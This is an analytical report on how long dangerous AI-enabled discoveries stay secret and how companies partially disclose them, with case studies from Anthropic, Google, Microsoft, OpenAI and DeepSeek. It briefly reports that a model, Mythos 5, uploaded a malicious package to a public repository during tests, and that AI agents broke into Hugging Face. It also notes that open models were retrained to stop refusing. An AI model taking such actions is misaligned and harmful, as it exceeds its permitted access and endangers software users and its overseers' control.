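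Publication also let people with no interest in safeguards download R1 and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The immediate danger was probably limited. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model too weak for most paid work probably wouldn't have helped much with a sophisticated attack. They think more recent open models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune, which would also make them useful to criminals.

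DeepSeek could have published the paper without the weights. Other developers could still have tested the training method, and people unable to train a large model would have gained little from the paper alone. But most academics cannot train a large model either, and they would have had no R1 to study.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match the abilities of closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a combined index. By this method, R1 was 130 days behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and five releases from then until December 2026 show no clear trend.

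| Estimate | What it compares | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on the day of its release | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The same model a month later | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best open model from the United States | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | General index of capabilities | About 4 months |
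| Epoch AI, 2026 | Index of cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |

The Mozilla figure and the general Epoch one are from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla used METR's measurements of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, so a delay of 4.4 months means they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could. The length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would eventually close the gap, but Mozilla also found that the gap reopens with each new generation of closed models.

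Cloutier and colleagues warn against measuring the gap with one fixed set of tests, because every test reflects the period when it was designed. An open model can catch up on an old test while still being well behind at the work customers now pay for.

The cybersecurity estimate is probably the most relevant for a developer worried about misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases it on GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open model on that index. If the delay stays the same, by about February 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best public models of July 2026. Defenders can fix many flaws in that time, but Bostrom's imaginary control mechanism, which took six months to design and test, would barely be ready.

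All these delays are measured from public release. As Raschka points out, closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer. A method can also become known well before anyone finishes building a competing model that uses it. The delays are therefore a better measure of how long a capability stays exclusive than of how long a particular idea stays secret.

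### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that cannot work out a method may be able to copy its results. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* gives Stanford's Alpaca as one of the first examples.

DeepSeek used its reinforcement learning method on an open model with 32 billion parameters, which then scored 47.0% on the AIME. When it instead trained the same model on examples generated with R1, the model scored 72.6%. For a developer with a small model, copying R1 in this way was both cheaper and more successful than using the original method.

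Developers have a good commercial reason to hide a model's reasoning, because it is the most useful part to copy. OpenAI never showed o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have trained R1 on large amounts of it, although any customer could collect o1's final answers and summaries.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models in breach of their terms of service. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. According to The Decoder, US authorities estimate that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost revenue. Tech Brew's *AI’s biggest rivals unite against China* describes the legal and political path to stopping it as murky.

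The companies have a financial motive to prevent copying, but copying also matters for safety. It shrinks the lead that a careful developer would need to take extra precautions, and the copier can leave out of its training data the examples in which the original model refused a dangerous request. Keeping the training method secret does nothing to prevent copying. A company has to detect and block the accounts collecting answers, show less of the reasoning, or keep the model off the market. Copying also requires access to the model, so a rival cannot use it to learn what an unreleased model has discovered and has to make the discovery independently.

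### The same discovery at two companies

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a given list of conditions. The hypothesis held that every method of solving it takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, but the companies' AI models each found a method whose time grows more slowly.

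Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October. An internal research model made the discovery without human input while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly 10 million words. On Monday 26 October, OpenAI announced its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic announced its result later that day and described OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) gives the same date for both announcements. By Wednesday, two outside researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

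The companies had little reason to withhold this result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the theorist Stefan Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does no more than try every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The episode still shows how quickly two similar companies can reach the same result.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports another case from 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released one later the same day. The two proofs establish lower bounds of different strengths, which suggests that neither company simply copied the other.

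Companies that publish on the same day may have made the discovery at different times. A company with a finished result has good reason to release it when a rival announces the same thing, and Anthropic had held its algorithm for ten days. The companies were also using similar models on the same well-known problems. A withheld answer to a problem nobody else is working on might stay secret for much longer.

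Rumours can shorten the delay further. They prompted OpenAI to start work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September, and it announced a proof a week later. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and, according to Scientific American, alleges that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI. If he is right, this was partly a leak and not an independent rediscovery. Even by OpenAI's account, a rumour of success led it to commit an enormous amount of computing power.

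Withholding a discovery on a famous problem may keep it from a rival with equally strong models for only days or weeks, and one company's restraint achieves little unless the rival holds back too. It may keep the discovery from everyone else for several months, until comparable models are available to the public. The few companies with the strongest models therefore have reason to agree on what to withhold, and any company acting alone has reason to tell defenders quickly.

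### Secrets that have lasted

These cases understate how long secrecy lasts. R1 and the two refutations are on record because somebody rediscovered the result and published it. If nobody has rediscovered a method, we can't yet measure how long it will stay secret, and if a rival rediscovers it but also keeps quiet, there is no public record. Many of the details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 may still be secret, as may most of MIRI's abandoned research and the quantum algorithm whose workings Google has withheld.

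Even o1 may partly belong on that list. DeepSeek found a way to reach similar scores, but outsiders cannot tell how closely it resembles OpenAI's. If OpenAI's method was more efficient, or had other advantages that the test scores do not show, the company may have kept that part of its lead for much longer than 130 days.

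## Partial disclosure: announcing a result without releasing the means

A few months of secrecy are useful only if defenders use them. In 2025 and 2026, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic each announced a dangerous result while withholding what an attacker would need to exploit it. Anthropic restricted access to an AI model unusually good at finding security flaws. Google withheld the design of a quantum attack on widely used encryption. Microsoft placed the sensitive data from a biosecurity study with an outside organisation.

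### Whether publication favours attack or defence

Publishing a dangerous finding helps both attackers and defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe set out what determines which side gains more. The gain to attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway, and whether they have the skill and money to use it. If criminals already know about a flaw, only the defenders learn anything from its publication. The gain to defenders depends on whether the finding helps them devise a fix, how completely the fix works and how quickly it reaches everyone at risk.

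Suppose, as a simplification, that attackers would discover a flaw on their own after *R* months, and that defenders need *F* months to fix it everywhere once they know about it. If the discoverer publishes immediately, attackers can exploit the flaw for *F* months. If the discoverer warns only the defenders, attackers have *F* − *R* months, or none if the fix comes first.

| Attackers would find it after | Defenders need | Exposure if published at once | Exposure if defenders hear first |
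|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 2 months | None |
| 2 months | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 2 months | 5 years | 5 years | 4 years 10 months |

These figures are invented, on the assumption that attackers can use a flaw as soon as they know about it and that no defender leaks it. In every row, telling nobody would be worse than warning defenders, because defenders would start work only after attackers had found the flaw.

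Ordinary software is often like the top row, because the company that wrote a program can usually send a complete correction to every user over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI research can be treated the same way, partly because nobody can patch some frauds, such as the faked voice on the telephone. Other defences, such as detectors of machine-written text, catch only some misuse. There may also be nobody to warn. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 responsible disclosure, but no manufacturer could have written a correction. Shevlane and Dafoe advise AI researchers to look at how a wide range of other fields handle dangerous knowledge, and to design rules for their own.

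Their doubts apply much less to an AI model whose main danger is that it finds flaws in software, because people can patch those flaws.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public. The programme's launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several security companies.

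The partners could use the model but did not receive its weights. This mattered because some of them, Google above all, compete with Anthropic. But keeping the training method secret probably offered little protection. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and its hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. Any developer that makes its models much better at programming can therefore expect them to get better at hacking too, whether or not it wants this.

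One of the flaws would have let an attacker crash machines over the internet if they ran OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nobody had noticed it for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers patched it, but 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched at the launch.

The partners then found flaws much faster than people could verify, report and patch them, so progress depended on the speed of those later steps. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws since the launch, or over 200 a day. In the calculation above, the model had made discovery very fast but left *F* almost unchanged. A long list of unpatched flaws is also dangerous, because anyone who stole it would not need the model to find them.

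Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the company's plan to widen access in response and gradually move its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Anthropic had also released Claude Security, which scans code using public models such as Claude Opus 4.8. This could reach some of the millions of organisations outside the programme, which otherwise had to wait for the partners' patches.

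The partners could check much of what Anthropic claimed, because the people who maintain a program can usually reproduce a reported flaw within hours or days. Outsiders could see the patches but could not test the model, and they relied on Anthropic for the number of flaws found and for the judgement that a general release would be too dangerous. Some independent observers accepted that judgement. The developer Simon Willison titled his post on the launch *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

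Anthropic said at the launch that such abilities would soon spread. It is hard to say exactly when a rival caught up, because companies do not run the same tests on unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so at least one competitor had models capable of a serious intrusion within about three months of the launch. Hundreds of agents worked together in that attack, so it does not show that any one of them was as skilled as Mythos Preview.

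Models that anyone can download take longer to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that they lag by six to seven months on cybersecurity, which would have put similar abilities in public hands by October or November if counted from April. The real delay may well be longer, since Epoch counts from the closed model's public release and Anthropic had been keeping this one private.

Even on the shortest of these estimates, the partners had several weeks to patch the most important programs before a rival's model could find the same flaws, which was a real benefit. But restricting who can use a model does not prevent accidents inside the company. During Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5, a later model, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

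### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In elliptic-curve cryptography, each user has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key, which is calculated by adding a fixed point on a curve to itself that number of times. This calculation is easy, but working backwards from the public key to the private key would take an ordinary computer far too long. A large enough quantum computer could do it quickly with Shor's 1994 algorithm. Bitcoin and Ethereum depend on this cryptography to establish who may spend a coin, and it also helps protect web traffic, private messages and electronic passports.

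In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google found a way to cut the resources the quantum attack needs by about a factor of ten. Google had published such improvements before, but Gidney recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that some people questioned whether it should publish this one. He thought a quantum computer able to break codes was unlikely to exist within years, but he put the chance above 10%. If one did, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time.

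Google compromised by publishing estimates of the quantum computing resources needed to attack elliptic curve cryptocurrencies while withholding the circuits, the sequences of quantum operations that carry out the attack. Its researchers argue in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that defenders need accurate estimates, because people who overestimate the difficulty of an attack will put off preparing for it. They compare their approach to responsible disclosure, in which an embargo may last much longer than usual if a flaw is hard to fix. Google also consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

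One version of the claimed attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made from hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation, and the number of these gates largely determines how long an attack takes. Babbush and colleagues estimate that either version would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier estimate.

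If each gate takes 15 microseconds, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. Half of the work is the same for every user, so an attacker can do it in advance. Once a victim reveals a public key by making a payment, the attacker would need about 9 minutes to find the private key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so the attacker might be able to redirect the money first.

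#### Proving a result without revealing it

Such a claim could move the price of a cryptocurrency, and people had good reason not to take Google's word for it. Google therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that someone has a result without learning what it is.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. A program takes two secret numbers, adds them and publishes the sum. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and gets 5, along with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof to confirm that the secret numbers add up to 5, but it doesn't reveal whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

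In Google's proof, the secret input was a quantum circuit. The program was a simulator that tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, counted its qubits and gates, and published upper limits on both. The simulator generated the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, so Google could not simply choose inputs the circuit happened to get right. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests about once in 8,000 attempts.

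The proof covers only the most computationally demanding step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. The full attack repeats that step 28 times. Google's circuit with the fewest qubits uses about 2.7 million Toffoli gates per addition, and looking up the point to be added takes another 0.2 million. The total is about 81 million gates, within the limit of 90 million. The rest of the argument relies on standard methods that other researchers can check.

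#### The forged proof

On 17 April, less than three weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of an even better circuit. The proof passed Google's own checks, but the circuit was impossible. Keegan Ryan, who created the proof, had found mistakes in Google's simulator. One let him write gates that the simulator carried out but did not count. Another let him erase a qubit, which is impossible in a real quantum circuit of this kind because every step has to be reversible. The forged proof certified an attack step with no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used about 6 million.

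Google corrected the code, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific claims. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published the simulator with thorough instructions, so openness about the checking made the secret result more credible. He concludes that a zero-knowledge proof shifts trust from Google's physicists to the programming language, the compiler and the software that produces the proof.

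#### Two months of secrecy

*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published on 1 June, gives a complete design that uses about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher also released the code. Gidney congratulated him and confirmed that the main ideas were the same as Google's. Judging by the dates of the two papers, the algorithm stayed secret for about two months, not the few days that Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*.

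Schrottenloher had worked out the method from Google's earlier publications. The most computationally demanding part of adding two points is a multiplication. Several months before, Google had described a more compact way of multiplying in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney says his team knew that anyone who read its previous papers could reconstruct the method. He had not expected the secret to last the year.

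The announcement also led directly to an open competition, ECDSA.Fail, to find better circuits. More than 100 people took part with the help of AI agents, posting each improvement for others to build on. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) notes that the competitors adopted the key design only after Schrottenloher had published his version of it. By 26 July their best circuit scored less than half of Google's figure for qubits multiplied by gates, according to Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) in *ECDSA.Fail*. The competition's rules made the task somewhat easier, but a version adapted for use in the full attack still scored about a third lower than Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both *ECDSA.Fail* and Google's paper.

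| Circuit for adding two points | Published | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million (hidden) |
| Google, fewest gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million (hidden) |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | April | 1,164 | 0 claimed, about 6 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
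| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The teams counted costs slightly differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

Gidney now thinks that Google should have published openly. Refusing to share a solution attracts attention, which he thinks could multiply the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold in a field as small as quantum computing. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, as Bostrom warned in his work on information hazards. And once a team proves that it has a valuable secret, criminals and governments know whom to threaten.

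Very small disclosures can give a secret away. Anthropic had briefed a cryptographer on one of the cryptographic weaknesses it was withholding, and in November 2026 the cryptographer posted only a hash of the paper's title. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that someone recovered the title by having AI models guess it.

Secrecy did not protect anyone during those two months, because nobody had a machine that could run the attack. The record in July was just under 100 logical qubits. Hiding the circuits would have helped only if they had stayed secret until quantum computers were nearly large enough to run them. An attacker without Google's improvements would then have needed about twice as many logical qubits as one who had them.

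The resource estimates were more useful. Replacing vulnerable cryptography takes years, and Google aims to finish its own replacement in 2029, so an early warning gives defenders time that keeping the circuits secret could not. Marin Ivezic, a consultant who advises companies on the transition, argues in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) that security teams had needed something like Schrottenloher's open version all along, because it let them examine the circuits behind the estimates. Similarly, Ryan points out that security researchers who find ordinary flaws commonly wait 30 days after a patch comes out before publishing the details, and that defenders benefit from eventually getting them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a patch is urgent, but it does not replace publishing the details.

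### Microsoft's study of DNA-order screening

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check customers' orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could help someone get past these checks. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the tools could do this in computer studies. The team kept the work confidential for about two years.

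The researchers used the time to warn and work with DNA manufacturers and makers of screening software, who could act on the problem, and some of whom became co-authors of the study. They wrote a fix that went to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. A preprint on the process appeared in December 2024, and the main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Science* in October 2025.

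The published paper describes the problem and the response, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and biosecurity experts review each request. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, and approved users sign an agreement that limits what they may do with it. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for a successor to take over if IBBIS can no longer look after the material.

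More people could check this result than could check Google's circuits or test Claude Mythos Preview. DNA companies could try the correction on their own systems, peer reviewers examined the study for *Science*, and qualified researchers can still request the data and repeat the analysis. Because Microsoft doesn't keep the archive itself, it has much less control over who sees the evidence. But the arrangement is slower than open publication, and a legitimate researcher without a well-known employer may find it harder to get access to the data.

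It is hard to say how long the secret will last. Someone with similar tools and expertise might repeat the study without the archive, and if they meant harm, they would have little reason to announce it. But the team distributed a correction before publishing the main paper, so a later leak should do less damage than one in 2023 would have.

The fix protects people only where suppliers use it. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) says that most screening is still voluntary and that standards differ between suppliers. Someone refused by one supplier can look for another that checks less carefully. Careful disclosure shortened the time needed to write the fix, but only governments can require every supplier to install it.

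### What partial disclosure needs

| | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the withheld material | Selected partners, who could use the model | Nobody outside the project | Companies able to fix the problem, then vetted researchers |
| Who could check the claim | Partners and the makers of affected software | Anyone who trusted the proof software | Companies, reviewers and vetted researchers |
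| How long it held | Perhaps three months before a rival came close | About two months | Unknown |

Partial disclosure works best when somebody can act on the warning. Microsoft found such people before its public announcement, and Anthropic found many, but too few to keep up with its model. Google could warn the owners of active Bitcoin accounts, who can move their coins once Bitcoin adopts safer cryptography. Babbush and colleagues note that more than 1.7 million bitcoins are in an old type of account that exposes its public keys. Many of the owners have lost their private keys or abandoned the coins. No embargo, however long, will help these owners, so the Bitcoin community and governments will have to decide what should happen to their coins.

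Anyone who shares dangerous material selectively has to decide who should receive it. Anthropic chose its own partners, and most of those it named were large companies. This was a sensible way to protect the most widely used software quickly, but it gave those companies a head start over smaller competitors and left Anthropic to judge when its own product was safe enough to sell more widely. An independent gatekeeper like IBBIS has less to gain from these decisions. A company could hand a dataset to such a gatekeeper more easily than a frontier model, which is expensive to run and extremely valuable to steal.

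Google needed no gatekeeper because it gave the circuits to nobody. It could do this because its claim was precise enough for a computer to check. A program can test whether a circuit adds two points correctly and count its gates. Nobody knows how to write a program that tests whether an AI model is too dangerous to release, or whether its developer has made it safe. A zero-knowledge proof might one day establish that a secret model got a certain score on a test, though proving every step of such a large computation would take a great deal of computing power. People would still have to decide whether the test measured the right thing, which requires evaluators who can examine the model and are free to publish unwelcome findings.

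## The unpublished cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, but they did not say what the weaknesses were. Google's hidden circuits, by contrast, would run only on a quantum computer that nobody has built. Supporters of the trust argument expect the leading developers to keep their most powerful results unpublished, and no other case comes closer to that than the December announcements.

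Cryptography uses hard mathematical problems to keep information secret and to prove who sent it. It protects bank logins, private chats and Wi-Fi networks, and helps keep hackers out of cars and power grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common methods. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three finished post-quantum standards in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). The move is urgent even without such a computer, because an attacker can steal encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, as the US National Security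 Agency (NSA) and two other agencies warned in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023).

### The attacks that Anthropic published

On 28 July Anthropic published two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to selected defenders in April. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains how the model found them.

The first was on HAWK, a way of signing digital messages that was a candidate for a further post-quantum standard and had survived two years of expert review. HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker recover the private key, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Claude found one, and the whole attack took about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work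 from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to be as strong as their designers intended.

The second attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher in which both sides share a key. AES-128, the version Claude studied, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the margin of safety. At one stage of the best earlier attack on seven rounds, the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. Claude found a way to avoid this, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical because the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), a cryptographer praises the work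 and suggests that Claude's failure to find a stronger attack may matter more than the improvement.

Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. The person supervising the HAWK work was not an expert in lattices. Claude at first treated AES as too well studied to be worth attacking, and a researcher with no special knowledge of cryptography kept it going with a few short messages urging it to look for something new. Checking was slower, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. A model like this lets people pay for serious code-breaking research that they could not do themselves.

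Anthropic handled the flaw in HAWK much as a security researcher handles a software flaw. It told the designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the attack with code that demonstrated it. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), the designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew HAWK. No user was at risk because nobody had deployed it. Anthropic ended its report by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects, and said academics, governments and industry would have to help answer that question.

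The papers that Anthropic released on 30 November were more delicate, because two of NIST's new standards also use lattices. On 16 November, Anthropic had sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's 21 cryptographers, most of them academics, advise on how to disclose a break. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers.

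The main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes them efficient but gives an attacker more to exploit. If the structured blocks have size *n* and their number stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible. But NIST's two lattice standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, which makes the attack much slower. According to CIRG, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions in use. CIRG advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, choose the strongest settings they can, and combine methods that rely on different mathematics.

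CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The algorithm behind that refutation was useless for solving real puzzles, so a result can look harmless in its own field and still help code-breakers.

### The findings that nobody published

In October, Birch noted that OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematical papers contained no cryptography. By late November, people were speculating that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, although *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to doubt this. The table separates what the companies and agencies have confirmed from what is known only from press reports.

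| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies begin private talks with US officials about their progress in cryptography | Press report |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes the attacks on HAWK and reduced AES | Published papers |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptographic research | Anonymous source |
| November | Google largely stops its own | Anonymous sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice papers | Published papers |
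| 2 December | US agencies warn that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use | Official statement |
| 3 December | The *New York Times* reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Anonymous sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | Company statement |
| 8 December | The NSA denies trying to slow technological progress | Official statement |

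On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office warned that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use", but said they posed no immediate and widespread threat to it. On the same day the NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA did not describe these methods as broken and does not currently approve any of them for such networks. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, endorsed the faster move.

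Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement of about 300 words, which remains the fullest official account of the findings.

| Question | Answer in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at the two companies, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| Where are they? | In the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed" |
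| Which algorithms do they affect? | Withheld |
| How would an attack work? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with the exact dates withheld |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No |
| How dangerous are they? | Not an immediate threat to the public |
| Who can see the findings? | The companies reported them to the US government and have restricted access |
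| What will the companies' models do? | Both companies are adding safeguards to commercial and internal models, to stop them helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography |

The companies also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) explains that many people had confused the two. The lattice papers are public and concern the new standards, while the unpublished findings appear to concern the older methods that those standards will replace.

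Several people have tried to work out which methods are weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had received a briefing and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that someone had broken P-256, a very common curve, but cautioned that cryptographers may call a cipher "broken" when an attack is faster than it should be, even if it would still take far too much computation to carry out. All three accounts suggest a weakness in elliptic curves, but they may all derive from the same leak or guess.

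### The NSA's reported request for a pause

The most detailed account of the talks with government is Axios's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work. Axios also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

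A Reuters report, reprinted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), adds that all three companies did pause. Its two anonymous sources said the NSA was considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see any important finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest US control on cryptography since the 1990s. Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) describes the whole national strategy for the moment as the pause plus cryptic announcements urging everyone to upgrade.

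On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) summarises the agency's position, which is that it works with AI companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies and does not want to slow technological progress. The agency could hold that view and still have asked for a pause on one subject. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, though they said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Sam Altman was more open about the government's authority. He said on a podcast that research into breaking codes was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what.

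### Why withholding may be justified

A flaw in an algorithm's mathematics can't be patched, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, including the makers of devices that rarely receive updates. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish this replacement, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

Some people therefore want different rules for flaws that nobody can fix quickly. A short deadline can make a software company hurry, but no single company can replace an algorithm for the whole internet, so a short deadline for such a flaw would mostly expose people who had no chance to act. When Google's researchers withheld their quantum circuits, they had argued for much longer embargoes in such cases. Altman also called encryption "a little bit of special case". Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about using the habits of computer security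 in AI research also apply to part of computer security itself.

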